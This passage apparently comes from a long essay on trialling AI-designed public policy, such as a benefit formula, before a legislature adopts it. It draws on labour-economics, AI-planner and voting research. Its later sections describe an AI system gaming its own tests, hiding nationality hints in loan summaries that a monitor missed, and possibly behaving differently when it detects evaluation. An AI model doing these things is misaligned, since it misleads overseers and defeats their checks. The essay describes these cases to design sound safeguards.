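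They also think that courts should make experiments easier to start than permanent rules. An agency would have to justify running the experiment, but not show that existing data supported the policy. That would suit an AI-designed policy, because the AI system could supply the predictions and the agency would not need to explain the reasoning behind them until it had results. It would also remove a check, since an agency could impose a rule on thousands of people without good reason to think it would work, simply by calling it a test.

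Legislatures present a different problem, because they may ignore good evidence. Abramowicz and colleagues therefore suggest "self-executing" experiments, in which the law states in advance what will follow from each result. Politicians who disagree about a policy's effects might accept such a law as a bet, since each side expects to win. A party that refused would invite suspicion that it doubted its own predictions. The bet needs a measure of success simple enough for everyone to follow, and the three scholars accept that this will be cruder than what a statistician would use.

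The worry that politicians will ignore results is justified. For the benefit formula, though, only failure should have an automatic consequence. A conditional sunset, for example, could end the formula automatically if it fails but still require a vote to renew it if it succeeds.

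## Why a successful pilot can fail at full scale

Parliament could be wrong to renew the benefit formula even after a clear gain in its trial. The trial covers only some claimants, but parliament needs to know how the formula would work if ordinary offices applied it to everyone, with no end date. The gain may be much smaller under those conditions, and assigning claimants at random does not prevent this.

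### Jobs taken from other people

A claimant who finds work sooner may have taken a job that another claimant would have got, which economists call displacement. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured displacement in France, where the government paid private agencies to give intensive help to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months.

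The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones and ran two lotteries. The first decided whether 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the eligible jobseekers in each market would be offered help, and the second chose the individuals. Nobody in the 0% markets could lose a job to a participant, so these markets showed what would have happened without the programme.

After eight months, unemployed people who were offered the help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same markets who were not. An ordinary trial would have measured only this gap, and the programme would have looked like a success. But the people who were not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in markets without the programme. Most of the gap therefore came from their losses.

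Crépon and colleagues also found that for every 1,000 people who took up the help, 36 got a stable job within eight months because of it, but 48 of the 2,300 people in the same markets who didn't get the help missed out on one as a result. An evaluator who ignored displacement would have credited the programme with 57 jobs. Even the participants' advantage had disappeared after a year.

These estimates are uncertain. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the team says it cannot rule out a net gain of zero, but does not claim that the programme destroyed jobs. The losses also appeared among men but not women, and the researchers could not explain why. Of the earlier studies they cite, a British one found no significant harm to people outside a similar programme, while a Danish one found signs of substantial harm.

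Whether participants displace others depends on how employers respond. If firms create enough new jobs when hiring becomes easier, nobody loses out. In a slump, few firms are hiring, so searching harder mostly changes who gets the jobs. The French results fit this. In high-unemployment areas during the recession that began in 2008, taking part raised a person's chance of a stable job by 14.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 elsewhere. In those same areas, the chance fell by 7.7 points for people left out. An ordinary pilot would therefore have shown the largest benefit where the programme did the most harm to others.

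The same thing could happen with the benefit formula. Suppose a town has 2,000 claimants and its employers will hire 1,030 of them whatever the rules are. The formula makes people quicker to apply for jobs.

| Who is on the formula | In work, on the formula | In work, on the old rules | Total in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1,030 of 2,000 (51.5%) | 1,030 |
| Half, chosen by lottery | 530 of 1,000 (53%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1,030 |
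| Everybody | 1,030 of 2,000 (51.5%) | – | 1,030 |

The evaluator correctly reports 53% in work against 50%, and the formula meets parliament's three-point target. But total employment hasn't risen, because each person who gained a job took one that someone else would have had.

In a large labour market, the jobs that a small pilot's participants take from other people are too few to detect. If 1,000 participants take 30 jobs from 199,000 other claimants, the others' employment rate falls by only 0.015 percentage points. The comparison group is practically unaffected, so the evaluator measures the participants' gain accurately but cannot see that total employment has not risen. For the same reason, Finland's basic-income trial could not have detected such losses.

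Displacement also affects how generous benefits should be. Crépon and colleagues report that Landais, Michaillat and Saez put the French estimates into a model of unemployment insurance. They calculated that benefits should replace ten percentage points more of a person's wage than the standard formula implies, and another five in bad times, because pressing people to search harder creates fewer jobs than it seems to. An AI system that learned only from comparisons between individuals would miss displacement and might set benefits too low.

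### Wages and rents

Employers won't change the wages they offer if a few thousand claimants in a pilot are in more of a hurry to find work, but they might if every claimant were. Wages would fall if people accepted worse offers. Wages could also rise, since people with better job prospects can hold out for higher pay, and firms might then open fewer vacancies.

Crépon and colleagues found no effect on wages, but this is only mildly reassuring about the formula. The eligible graduates made up an average of 19% of the young people looking for similar work, whereas the formula would cover everyone on unemployment benefit.

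Rents could be a bigger problem. Suppose the formula pays more to people whose rent is higher. In a pilot with scattered participants, few landlords would know about the formula or have reason to respond to it. Once the whole country was on it, landlords in poor districts would know that many of their tenants could pay more, and they would capture some of the extra benefit by raising rents. An evaluator who followed only the claimants in the pilot would have no warning of this.

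### Favourable places

Most governments look for pilot sites that are willing and able to take part, rather than choosing them at random. These are often the places where a policy works best. When researchers evaluating American job training in the 1980s approached 200 sites, 16 agreed to take part.

Allcott (2015) measured the resulting error in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, using trials run by Opower, an American company that worked with electricity suppliers to send households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials, with 508,000 households, to predict the results of the other 101, adjusting for differences between the households. His predictions overestimated the savings by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, which is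 a large error given that press reports put the programme's savings at around 2%.

Richer and more environmentally minded areas had joined early, and their residents responded more. Suppliers had also started with heavy users of electricity, who had more to cut. None of this required cheating, because it makes sense to begin where a programme will do the most good, as long as nobody expects the same results everywhere.

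The consequences can be more serious in medicine. Allcott describes two large 1990s trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons whose patients had seldom died. The operation proved fairly effective in the trials, and its use then nearly doubled. But death rates were higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some patients there might have done better on drugs.

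The largest body of evidence on how governments choose pilot sites comes from China. Since the 1980s, its central government has tried out policies in a few places, often in several waves, before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) traced 633 such experiments through nearly 20,000 government documents. Under official guidance, the sites should be fairly representative. But in 80.7% of the experiments they were richer on average than the places left out, although the difference was statistically clear in only about half.

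Careers and connections explain part of this. Local politicians who took part in a successful experiment were more likely to be promoted, and cities whose leaders had the most to gain from promotion took part in more experiments. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned 28.8% more experiments to that province. The central government also tended to avoid places with recent unrest.

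Favourable selection is common but not universal. Wang and Yang cite other research that found little of it in cash-transfer and small-loan trials initiated by two international research organisations. With the benefit formula, though, the districts most likely to volunteer would be those with spare staff and plenty of vacancies.

### Better staff and more money

A policy can also fail because different people run it at full scale. In earlier trials in western Kenya and India, primary pupils' test scores rose when schools hired extra teachers on fixed-term contracts. When Kenya's government began to reform teacher hiring nationwide, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues built a randomized trial into the reform (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). An international charity offered the contracts in some schools, and the government offered identical contracts in others.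 The trial covered all eight provinces, according to the team's briefing *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions* (2012).

The charity's teachers raised test scores significantly, and the government's had no effect. Measurable differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that the government had trouble carrying out the programme and that expanding it set off political forces that a small pilot had not.

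Chinese officials made a special effort for pilots too. While an experiment was under way, local governments spent about 5% more in the relevant area, such as agriculture or infrastructure. Wang and Yang found no such increase when the same policies went national. They also found that the central government did not fully allow for this extra spending. If a test site received a windfall from land sales during an experiment, the policy was more likely to be adopted nationally, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After adoption, places that resembled the test sites benefited most.

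Some policies also seem to depend on a politician's backing. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports that other cities' adoption of a Chinese policy fell by about 40% as soon as the politician who created it left office. If the drop occurs because officials promote their own policies, a policy may spread without having worked especially well.

A government testing the formula could limit the pilot offices to the staff and money that every office would get later. This would be hard to enforce, since a jobcentre manager who knows that parliament is watching will assign her best staff to the pilot. The government also couldn't simply stop rewarding officials for successful pilots, because fewer of them would then run any.

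### A trial that everyone knows will end

People may behave differently under a temporary policy. Suppose the formula would pay a claimant 20 a week more if she moved to a town with more vacancies, and moving costs 2,500. Under a permanent policy, she would recover the cost in about two and a half years. If she lost her job halfway through a three-year trial, she would get only eighteen months of extra payments, so she would sensibly stay where she was. The trial would understate how many people would move under a permanent policy.

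A trial can also overstate how much people will respond to a policy. If the formula is generous to people who retrain, some will retrain during the trial because they don't expect the offer to last. The evaluator would see a surge in training that a permanent policy wouldn't produce.

A government could guarantee the new terms to a randomly chosen group for ten years instead of three and see whether its members behave differently. This would cost more, and it would bind the state to a formula that parliament might reject.

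### Pilots that nobody hears about

The best-known comparison between pilots and policies at scale concerns nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded reminder letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected all 126 randomized trials, covering 23 million people, by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that use such methods in government. The average nudge in these trials increased the share of people who took the encouraged action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

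DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication rather than to policies losing their effect at scale. Journals prefer striking results, and small trials can produce significant results only if the estimated effect is large. With 1,200 claimants in each group, for example, an estimated gain of less than about four points would not be significant. If journals published only significant gains, a formula that really added one point would appear to add at least four.

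Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudge the two sets of trials used. According to an earlier version of the study, some nudges relied on personal contact and others on letters. The nudge units' smaller figure is therefore mostly a more accurate estimate, not a sign that bigger programmes work worse. A government should publish every pilot it starts, including those it abandons, and citizens should be suspicious of a formula whose supporters can point only to its successes.

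### What the remedies cost

Assigning whole labour markets at random lets researchers measure displacement, but it requires a much larger trial. The French study's 235 markets were spread over about half of the country. The markets must also be fairly self-contained. In France only 17% of the eligible young people who found work had to move for it, but where people move or commute further, some of the losses will fall outside the study area.

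Varying the share of people on the policy, as the French team did, can show whether the losses grow as more people join, which gives a government some basis for predicting what will happen at 100%. But it makes the estimates less precise. The eligible graduates were such a small part of the market that raising the share of them offered help from 25% to 75% changed the share of all young jobseekers offered it by only 9.5 points. Crépon and colleagues could not statistically distinguish markets with different shares, so they relied mainly on comparing markets with and without the programme. A trial of the formula could do better, since every claimant would be eligible.

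A government can also widen a policy in stages and stop if the results get worse. Chinese governments tested a reform of county finances in 1,246 counties over more than ten waves, starting in developed regions and moving to poorer ones inland. The experiment ended in 2015, and the reform never became national policy. Carbon trading went national after one wave in seven places, all among the country's most developed. Widening slowly gives a fairer test, but the county experiment took over a decade. Parliament should give the latest stage more weight than the average of all stages, because Opower's results got weaker as the programme spread.

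Choosing sites by lottery removes the bias towards favourable places, but some unwilling districts will run the policy badly. That will disappoint its supporters, although those districts would have to run it if parliament adopted it nationally.

### Knowing why it worked

Nobody can test a policy under every condition it will meet, so at some point someone has to judge whether a result will carry over. Allcott states the usual condition, called external unconfoundedness. In its simplest form, it requires that people in the pilot gain as much on average as people elsewhere who share the same recorded characteristics. If so,

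expected gain nationally = Σ (share of claimants nationally with characteristics x) · (average gain in the pilot for people with characteristics x),

summed over every combination of characteristics x.

Suppose the formula raises employment by six percentage points among claimants who have a car, because it pushes them towards distant vacancies, and has no effect on those without one. In a pilot town where half the claimants have cars, it raises employment by three points overall. In a country where only a fifth do, it will raise it by 1.2. An evaluator who knows that cars matter can work this out from the pilot, but one who doesn't will predict three.

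To choose the right characteristics, the evaluator needs some idea of why the policy works, which is the understanding the pilot was supposed to make unnecessary. This is easy for some policies. Luo and colleagues describe Chinese wind farms that could not cover their costs because central mandates put them in provinces with little wind. That result was predictable because wind farms obviously need wind. But nobody knows which conditions an opaque formula depends on, so its designers could record hundreds of characteristics and still leave out the one that matters. A World Bank blog post on Allcott's research calls it "notoriously difficult" to measure everything relevant.

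The problem is serious, but citizens can address it without understanding everything about the formula. Crépon and colleagues used a general theory of labour markets to predict that displacement would be worse in a slump, and their data supported the prediction. Economists could make the same prediction about the formula without being able to explain any of its payments, but they would have much more trouble predicting whether it would suit a fishing town.

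The usual reply is to run more trials. Allcott quotes the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who recommend supplementing a limited study with more evidence until "a more general picture begins to emerge". More trials can work without any theory if the government chooses the places at random, because car owners, fishing towns and everything else that matters will then appear in roughly the right proportions, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

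Suppose that 20 randomly chosen towns try the formula, that the average gain is three points, and that the true gain varies between towns with a standard deviation of two points. Leaving aside the error in measuring each town, the standard error of the average is 2/√20, or about 0.45 points. Parliament could be fairly confident that the formula would add between 2.1 and 3.9 points in the average town, but the gain in any particular town could plausibly be anything from minus one to seven. A mayor therefore couldn't tell whether her own town would lose, even though the result may be enough for a national vote.

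Repeating a pilot shows only the effects of conditions that vary between trials. Contract teachers had succeeded in Kenya and India, but they produced no benefit when the Kenyan government tried them. Twenty trials of the formula will not show what happens in a recession if they all take place during a boom, or what happens when everyone takes part if each covers a small part of its labour market. Allcott doubts that even 111 trials allowed an unbiased prediction of Opower's nationwide effect, because the places that joined differed from the rest in ways he couldn't measure. But he also found that randomized trials elsewhere predicted a site's results better than non-experimental methods applied at that site.

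As a further safeguard, Parliament could treat national adoption as another trial by keeping a tenth of labour markets, chosen by lottery, on the old rules for a few years after the rest of the country switches. People in those areas would have reason to complain about unequal treatment, and comparing them with the rest of the country would still miss any effect of the policy on wages or prices that reached them too.

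## When an AI system designs the policy that is on trial

A pilot can be misleading no matter who designed the policy. An AI designer adds another problem, because it may have compared thousands or millions of versions and chosen the one that scored best, and a version can score well for the wrong reasons. Researchers have been building AI policy designers since about 2020, mostly for simulated economies and small games.

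### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, simulated an economy in which four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for money. Each agent learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to earn money without working too hard. A separate AI planner set income tax rates at the start of each simulated year and learned to raise social welfare. Because every tax change altered how the agents worked, the team first exposed them to random tax rates and started the planner's search only once the agents could respond sensibly to many different taxes.

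The planner was compared with no tax, a simplified version of the US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates the best rates from how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a very simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula. With four agents who could trade, it beat the formula by 8% on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people on low incomes, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

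In the four-agent economy, the planner put its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on the incomes just above and below them. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the economies were too complex for anyone to explain the tax schedules intuitively, so these taxes are an early example of the kind of policy citizens might have to approve on trial. The simulated high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. The team thought its results were not ready for real use, and a companion paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), declined to endorse the learned policies for actual policymaking.

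### Democratic AI

Nobody voted on those taxes, but *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI designer that DeepMind trained to win votes.

People played an investment game in groups of four. In each round, every player received some coins, kept some and put the rest into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among the players. One player always received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. The team developed its rule in a loop:

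1. People played the game, and the team recorded what they did.
2. The team trained neural networks to play and vote as people would.
3. The designer tried out rules on these virtual players and learned which rules won the most votes.
4. New people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a final set of rounds for real money. Their data improved the virtual players, and the loop began again.

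Players knew how the game worked but had to learn from experience what each rule did. The vote was therefore a small version of provisional adoption, with results within minutes.

| Rival rule | Share voting for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.1% |
| Each player gets back her own contribution plus its growth | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of her coins each player contributed | 54.5% |
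| A rule from an AI trained on perfectly selfish, rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees, trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won | 63.3% |

The AI's rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When the starting amounts were most unequal, the AI's rule did no better than the rival rule that also rewarded fractions. The designer trained on rational players did badly when players started with different amounts, because it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richer player then stopped contributing, and everyone lost.

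The experiment shows that people will vote for an AI-designed rule after playing under it. But it lasted about half an hour, the stakes were a few pounds, and players would see any harm from a rule at once. Koster and colleagues also warn that a designer trained to win majorities may neglect minorities, and they reject the idea of "AI government".

A later DeepMind experiment tested whether people could do without the opaque rule. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) had an AI system share out a common pool that shrank unless players gave something back. Players earned about 150% more under its rule than under the best of three simple rules. The team noticed that the AI shared more equally when the pool was full and that it briefly shut out players who gave nothing. They then wrote a short formula that imitated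 the first pattern. The formula divided a fraction (R/200)²² of the pool equally among all players, where R was the size of the pool and 200 its maximum, and divided the rest in proportion to what each player had just given back. When the pool was 90% full, only about a tenth of it was shared equally.

In the final comparison, a retrained AI rule earned players more in total than the imitation. Players still preferred the imitation, which they found fairer and easier to understand. It also left them more equal, so we can't tell how much their preference depended on understanding it. Even so, a government could reasonably ask for a simple imitation of the benefit formula and test both. If the imitation did nearly as well, parliament could ratify a policy that people understood.

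### Larger simulations

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 have focused more on the simulation than on finding real voters. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models both as the tax planner and as up to 100 workers, with incomes and backgrounds modelled on American census data. In one version, the workers elected their planner each year after reading the candidates' platforms. The planner reached 90% of the best attainable welfare when a tax year lasted 128 steps, but only 62% when it lasted 8, because the workers were still adjusting when the tax changed again. Reviewing a real policy too early could mislead its designer in the same way.

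*EconGym* (2025) offers more than 25 economic tasks, including pensions and monetary policy, and reports that AI did best in complex settings when classical economic methods guided it. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) describes a planner that infers the hidden traits of simulated people and sets incentives accordingly. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the common-pool problem on networks, where people share resources only with their neighbours, and looks for rules that remain explainable.

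Simulated people may be poor substitutes for real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built AI agents from the profiles of participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. DeepMind's virtual players were much more accurate, but they had learned from thousands of people playing the same game. No government has comparable data on how people respond to an untried benefit formula, so the designer would have to search for a good formula using a partly wrong simulation.

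### The best of many candidates

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A search over many policies can produce this effect without any dishonesty.

Suppose an AI system scores N candidate benefit formulas in a simulation. Their true effects on employment average zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each score equals the true effect plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of two points. If both follow the bell curve, then on average

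score of the best-scoring candidate = z · √(1² + 2²)

true effect of that candidate = z · 1² / √(1² + 2²),

where z is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates searched | Score of the winner | True effect of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 7.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 points | 2.2 points |

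The search is worth doing because the best of a million candidates really is better than the best of ten. But the score overstates the winner's effect fivefold, and the gap in points between the score and the true effect widens as the search grows.

Whether a trial corrects this depends on where the error comes from. If the simulation was simply inaccurate, the errors won't recur among real claimants. A trial of the winner among 1,000 candidates would show a gain of about 1.4 points, below parliament's three-point target. The trial would reveal the shortfall without anyone needing to understand the formula.

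But the measure itself may be wrong. Suppose officials count everyone who stops claiming as having found work, and some formulas are so unpleasant to deal with that people give up. The trial will repeat that error and show a gain of 7.2 points when the true gain is 1.4. Random assignment and a larger sample don't help, because the evaluator still counts people who gave up as having found work.

The result would be worse if the formulas that make people give up also tended to lower employment. With a correlation of −0.6 between the true effect and the error, the best-scoring of 1,000 formulas would appear to raise employment by 5.2 points while actually lowering it by 0.4.

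Searching within the trial creates the same problem on a smaller scale. If a government tests 20 useless formulas on 4,350 people each, against one comparison group of the same size, the best one will seem to add about 1.4 points on average. The winning formula therefore needs a second trial.

### Benefits before the review date

A designer can also pick a policy whose benefits come early. Suppose one policy raises employment by two points every year for ten years, and another raises it by four points every year for three years and then lowers it by one point every year for seven. The yearly effects of the first policy add up to six points after three years and twenty after ten, while those of the second add up to twelve and then five. If the review comes after three years, an AI system instructed to get the best result by then will choose the second policy. It doesn't need to deceive anyone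 to do this, because its instructions gave the later years no value.

This problem leaves the trial's figures correct, unlike a faulty count. Claimants really are finding work, perhaps because the formula pushes them into the first job available. Parliament could require the designer to optimise over ten years rather than three, and to publish a forecast for each year before the trial starts. A sharp fall in the forecast for the fourth year would be a good reason to refuse the trial. However, the evaluator could check only the first three years' forecasts before the vote, and the later ones would rest on the simulation alone.

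### Behaving differently during a test

A policy could also work one way during the trial and another way afterwards. In 2015, for example, American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and switched the full exhaust controls on only during them.

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. If a system can tell tests from ordinary use, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The danger depends on whether parliament has adopted a fixed formula or an AI system that continues to set payments itself. A fixed formula can treat the trial period differently only if one of its variables reveals the trial, such as the date or the claimant's district. An AI system that continues to set payments has far more clues, including news reports about its own trial.

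Parliament can reduce this danger by adopting a fixed formula and requiring a new trial for any later version. The evaluator can then enter the same invented claimant's details twice, with one date before the review and one after it, and see whether the payment changes. That check is much less reliable for a live system, which might also detect that the claimant is invented.

### Approval before or after the results

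People who train AI systems also face the question of whether to judge a system's work before or after seeing its results, and two papers from January 2025 give opposite answers.

Chatbot developers commonly train their models on ratings that people give right after reading an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for making people optimistic. They trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulation showed how the purchase turned out. Another AI model gave these ratings, and 200 people then tried the finished assistants.

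| Assistant trained on | Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Shoppers could hardly tell the assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had a feature that neither had. A vote on the benefit formula before its trial is like an immediate rating because it rewards whoever makes the policy sound best. This supports holding the decisive vote at the end of the trial.

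Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, warn that rewarding outcomes creates a different problem. An AI system that learns from final results can discover a sequence of steps that raises its score in ways its overseers do not notice. They therefore change what the system tries to maximise at each step:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of the step.

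The approval is a forecast of how useful the step will be, and it must not depend on what actually happens next.

In one experiment, an AI model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers kept back. Under MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs were better.

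In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected them from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The hints did not appear under MONA, but they came back when the researchers based approval on what a separate, unchanging copy of the model decided after reading the summary, because the hints influenced that copy too.

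Farquhar and colleagues cite this result as an objection to the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues propose. The objection is weaker for the shopping assistant, since nothing it said could change whether a television had the feature. But a benefit formula is meant to change what people do, so its designer has many ways to influence the results.

Both papers tested models that were small by 2025 standards, on tasks of a few steps. Liang and colleagues concede that simple simulations may not capture long processes with several stages, and most public policy is such a process. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They had also told their programming model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

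MONA's larger difficulty for ratification is that it restricts an AI system to plans its overseers can see are good, so they again need the understanding that a trial was supposed to replace. It would also exclude excellent plans that baffle overseers, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder.

Farquhar and colleagues advise dividing a task into the largest steps that people can judge accurately, and Parliament can use this part of the idea. Before the trial, legislators could decide which facts about a claimant the formula may use, how low a payment may fall and how much it may change in a month. They can debate each of these limits without understanding the whole calculation, and leave the formula's overall effect to the second vote.

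It also matters who learns from the results. Parliament can use them to decide whether to keep the formula without using them to train the AI system that designed it. But if that system gets the results and submits a new formula after every failure, the trials become part of its training. A pass after ten attempts is then much weaker evidence that the formula works than a pass on the first.

### Keeping the designer away from the score

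The obvious safeguard is to have someone other than the system that designed the policy choose the measures and collect the data. In the example of claimants who give up, wage records from the tax authority would have shown the true gain of 1.4 points instead of 7.2.

Having someone other than the designer choose the measures is not enough if the designer has the full list. The evaluator could withhold some, as the researchers did with their better programming tests. This seems to conflict with the rule that parliament should fix its criteria before the trial. A workable compromise is for the law to name the main outcomes, while the state auditor lodges a sealed list of additional measures and opens it at the review date. Nobody could then choose the measures to suit the results. If employment had risen but the sealed measures of earnings and health had not, parliament would have reason to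 look more closely.

Keeping the criteria secret prevents citizens from arguing about them beforehand. A capable AI system might also guess most of them, but that matters less than it seems, because a formula that does well on everything a government might plausibly check is fairly close to what the government wants.

Withholding the trial's results from the AI system until after the vote stops it from adjusting the formula to the measurements. But withholding them delays improvements, and it would be wrong to leave a harmful error in place for three years to protect an experiment. Officials should be able to correct such errors at once, and the evaluator should record each correction so that parliament knows which version it is judging.

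Independent evaluators need access to the formula as well as the results. The loan monitor failed because it read only the summaries. The researchers found the bias by changing only an applicant's nationality and checking whether the decision changed. An evaluator could test the benefit formula the same way, with thousands of pairs of invented claimants, without understanding why the formula pays what it does.

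Finally, the evaluators need the right incentives. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a prediction market, in which people bet on results, might not expose the loan model's trick, because traders who spotted it could bet on a high score and keep quiet. A government should therefore pay evaluators to find out how a formula achieved its results, not only to predict whether it will pass.

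## How voters decide whether to continue a trial

Voters may not base their decision on a policy's average effect, even when they have an honest evaluation of it. A claimant who has lived under the benefit formula for three years has some idea whether it has been good for her, and she may care more about that than about a gain of three percentage points in national employment. Economists have modelled what happens when people vote on whether to continue a policy while they are still learning how it affects them.

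### Learning who the winners are

*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) describes a group that votes at every moment, by majority rule, on whether to use a safe policy or a risky one. The safe policy pays everyone the same known amount. The risky policy is good for some people and bad for others. Everyone starts with the same chance of benefiting from it, and one person's outcome doesn't help predict anyone else's.

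People learn whether they are winners or losers from the risky policy only by living under it. Winners receive benefits in lumps at random times and losers receive nothing, so a first lump proves that someone is a winner. Losers can never be certain that they are losers, but the longer someone waits without a lump, the less likely she is to be a winner. If the group goes back to the safe policy, learning stops, so nobody ever has a reason to reopen the question.

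Suppose that the safe policy pays 1 a year, and that the risky policy pays winners 2 a year on average and losers 0. Each person has a 60% chance of being a winner, good news reaches winners at a rate of 0.4 a year, and people discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a year. After t years without good news, someone's chance of being a winner is

p(t) = 0.6 · e^(−0.4t) / (0.6 · e^(−0.4t) + 0.4).

A person deciding only for herself would put up with a poor expected payoff for a while, because she might discover that she is a winner and could then keep the policy for good. She gives up when her belief falls to

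p* = (r/λ) · s / [(r/λ) · g + g − s],

where s is the safe payoff, g the payoff to a winner, λ the rate at which good news arrives and r the discount rate. Here p* is 1/6, which she reaches after about five years. Her expected payoff from the risky policy drops below 1 a year once her belief is under one half, so for the last four of those years she is paying for information.

A very large electorate ends the trial after about one year, when voters who are still unsure have a one-half chance of being winners. A voter among millions knows that her single vote won't decide whether the policy continues, whether she turns out to be a winner or a loser. Learning which she is therefore has no value to her, and she compares only the expected payoffs. By then 20% of people know that they are winners. The other 80% vote to stop, although half of them are winners who haven't found out yet. The policy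 would have given an average payoff of 1.2 per person per year, compared with 1 for the safe policy.

Strulovici identifies two risks that make people more cautious in a group than they would be alone. In the **loser trap**, the winners have a majority and keep the risky policy in force for people who would have left it. In **winner frustration**, people who still doubt that they will win have the majority and end the policy for those who want to keep it. He measures each risk as the loss a voter expects compared with having sole control, and the two add up to the whole expected loss from sharing control.

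His formulas give these results for the example:

| Who decides | Belief at which people without good news stop | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| Three people, nobody yet a known winner | 0.32 | 2.9 |
| Three people, one known winner | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| A very large electorate | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The committee of three continues the trial longer once one member has won, even though one more winner would give the winners control. The other two continue only because they hope to win themselves, and winning is worth little if the rest of the committee then ends the policy. That is less likely when another member has already won and will always vote to keep the policy. When a second member wins, the third member's prospects suddenly get worse, because the two winners can outvote her.

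The example also shows that a policy's survival can depend on the review date. Suppose the large electorate agrees not to vote until a fixed date. If the vote is held after three years, 42% of people know that they have won, and the remaining 58%, who each have a 31% chance of being a winner, end the policy. If it is held after five years, 52% know that they have won, and they keep the policy for good. The five-year review gives a higher average payoff but leaves 40% of the population in the loser trap.

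Strulovici finds that committing to a policy for a fixed period can help when people start out optimistic and have a good idea of how many will gain from it. Otherwise, voting less often can make matters worse, because people lose the chance to react to news. Even if the truth could be learned at once, a large group may still refuse to try a policy because of the loser trap, while a lone decision-maker would try almost anything.

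The model leaves out that most voters will never claim unemployment benefit and that some will vote for what they think is best for other people. If voters tend to gain or lose together, both risks shrink. The model also assumes that voters can learn about a policy only by adopting it. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) looks at the opposite case, in which a group learns about a project only while it keeps the safe option. That may suit decisions about a bridge or a merger, but claimants are unlikely to learn how an opaque formula will affect them by studying it for longer.

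### When the chance to experiment makes people worse off

The usual case for a trial is that it can't do much harm, because you can stop if it goes badly. Economists call the value of being able to react "option value." For a single decision-maker it is never negative, and it isn't negative in the example above either.

Strulovici shows that the value of a trial can be negative for a group when bad news can arrive as well as good. Suppose three voters decide by majority rule. If one learns that the policy hurts her, she will always vote to stop, so either of the others can end it by joining her. Neither risks being stuck with a policy she wants to end, so they continue it for longer. If one learns that the policy helps her, each of the other two worries that the other will be the next to benefit, creating a majority that could keep the policy against her wishes, so they stop sooner. Each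 voter therefore tends to see the policy continue if it has hurt her and end if it has helped her.

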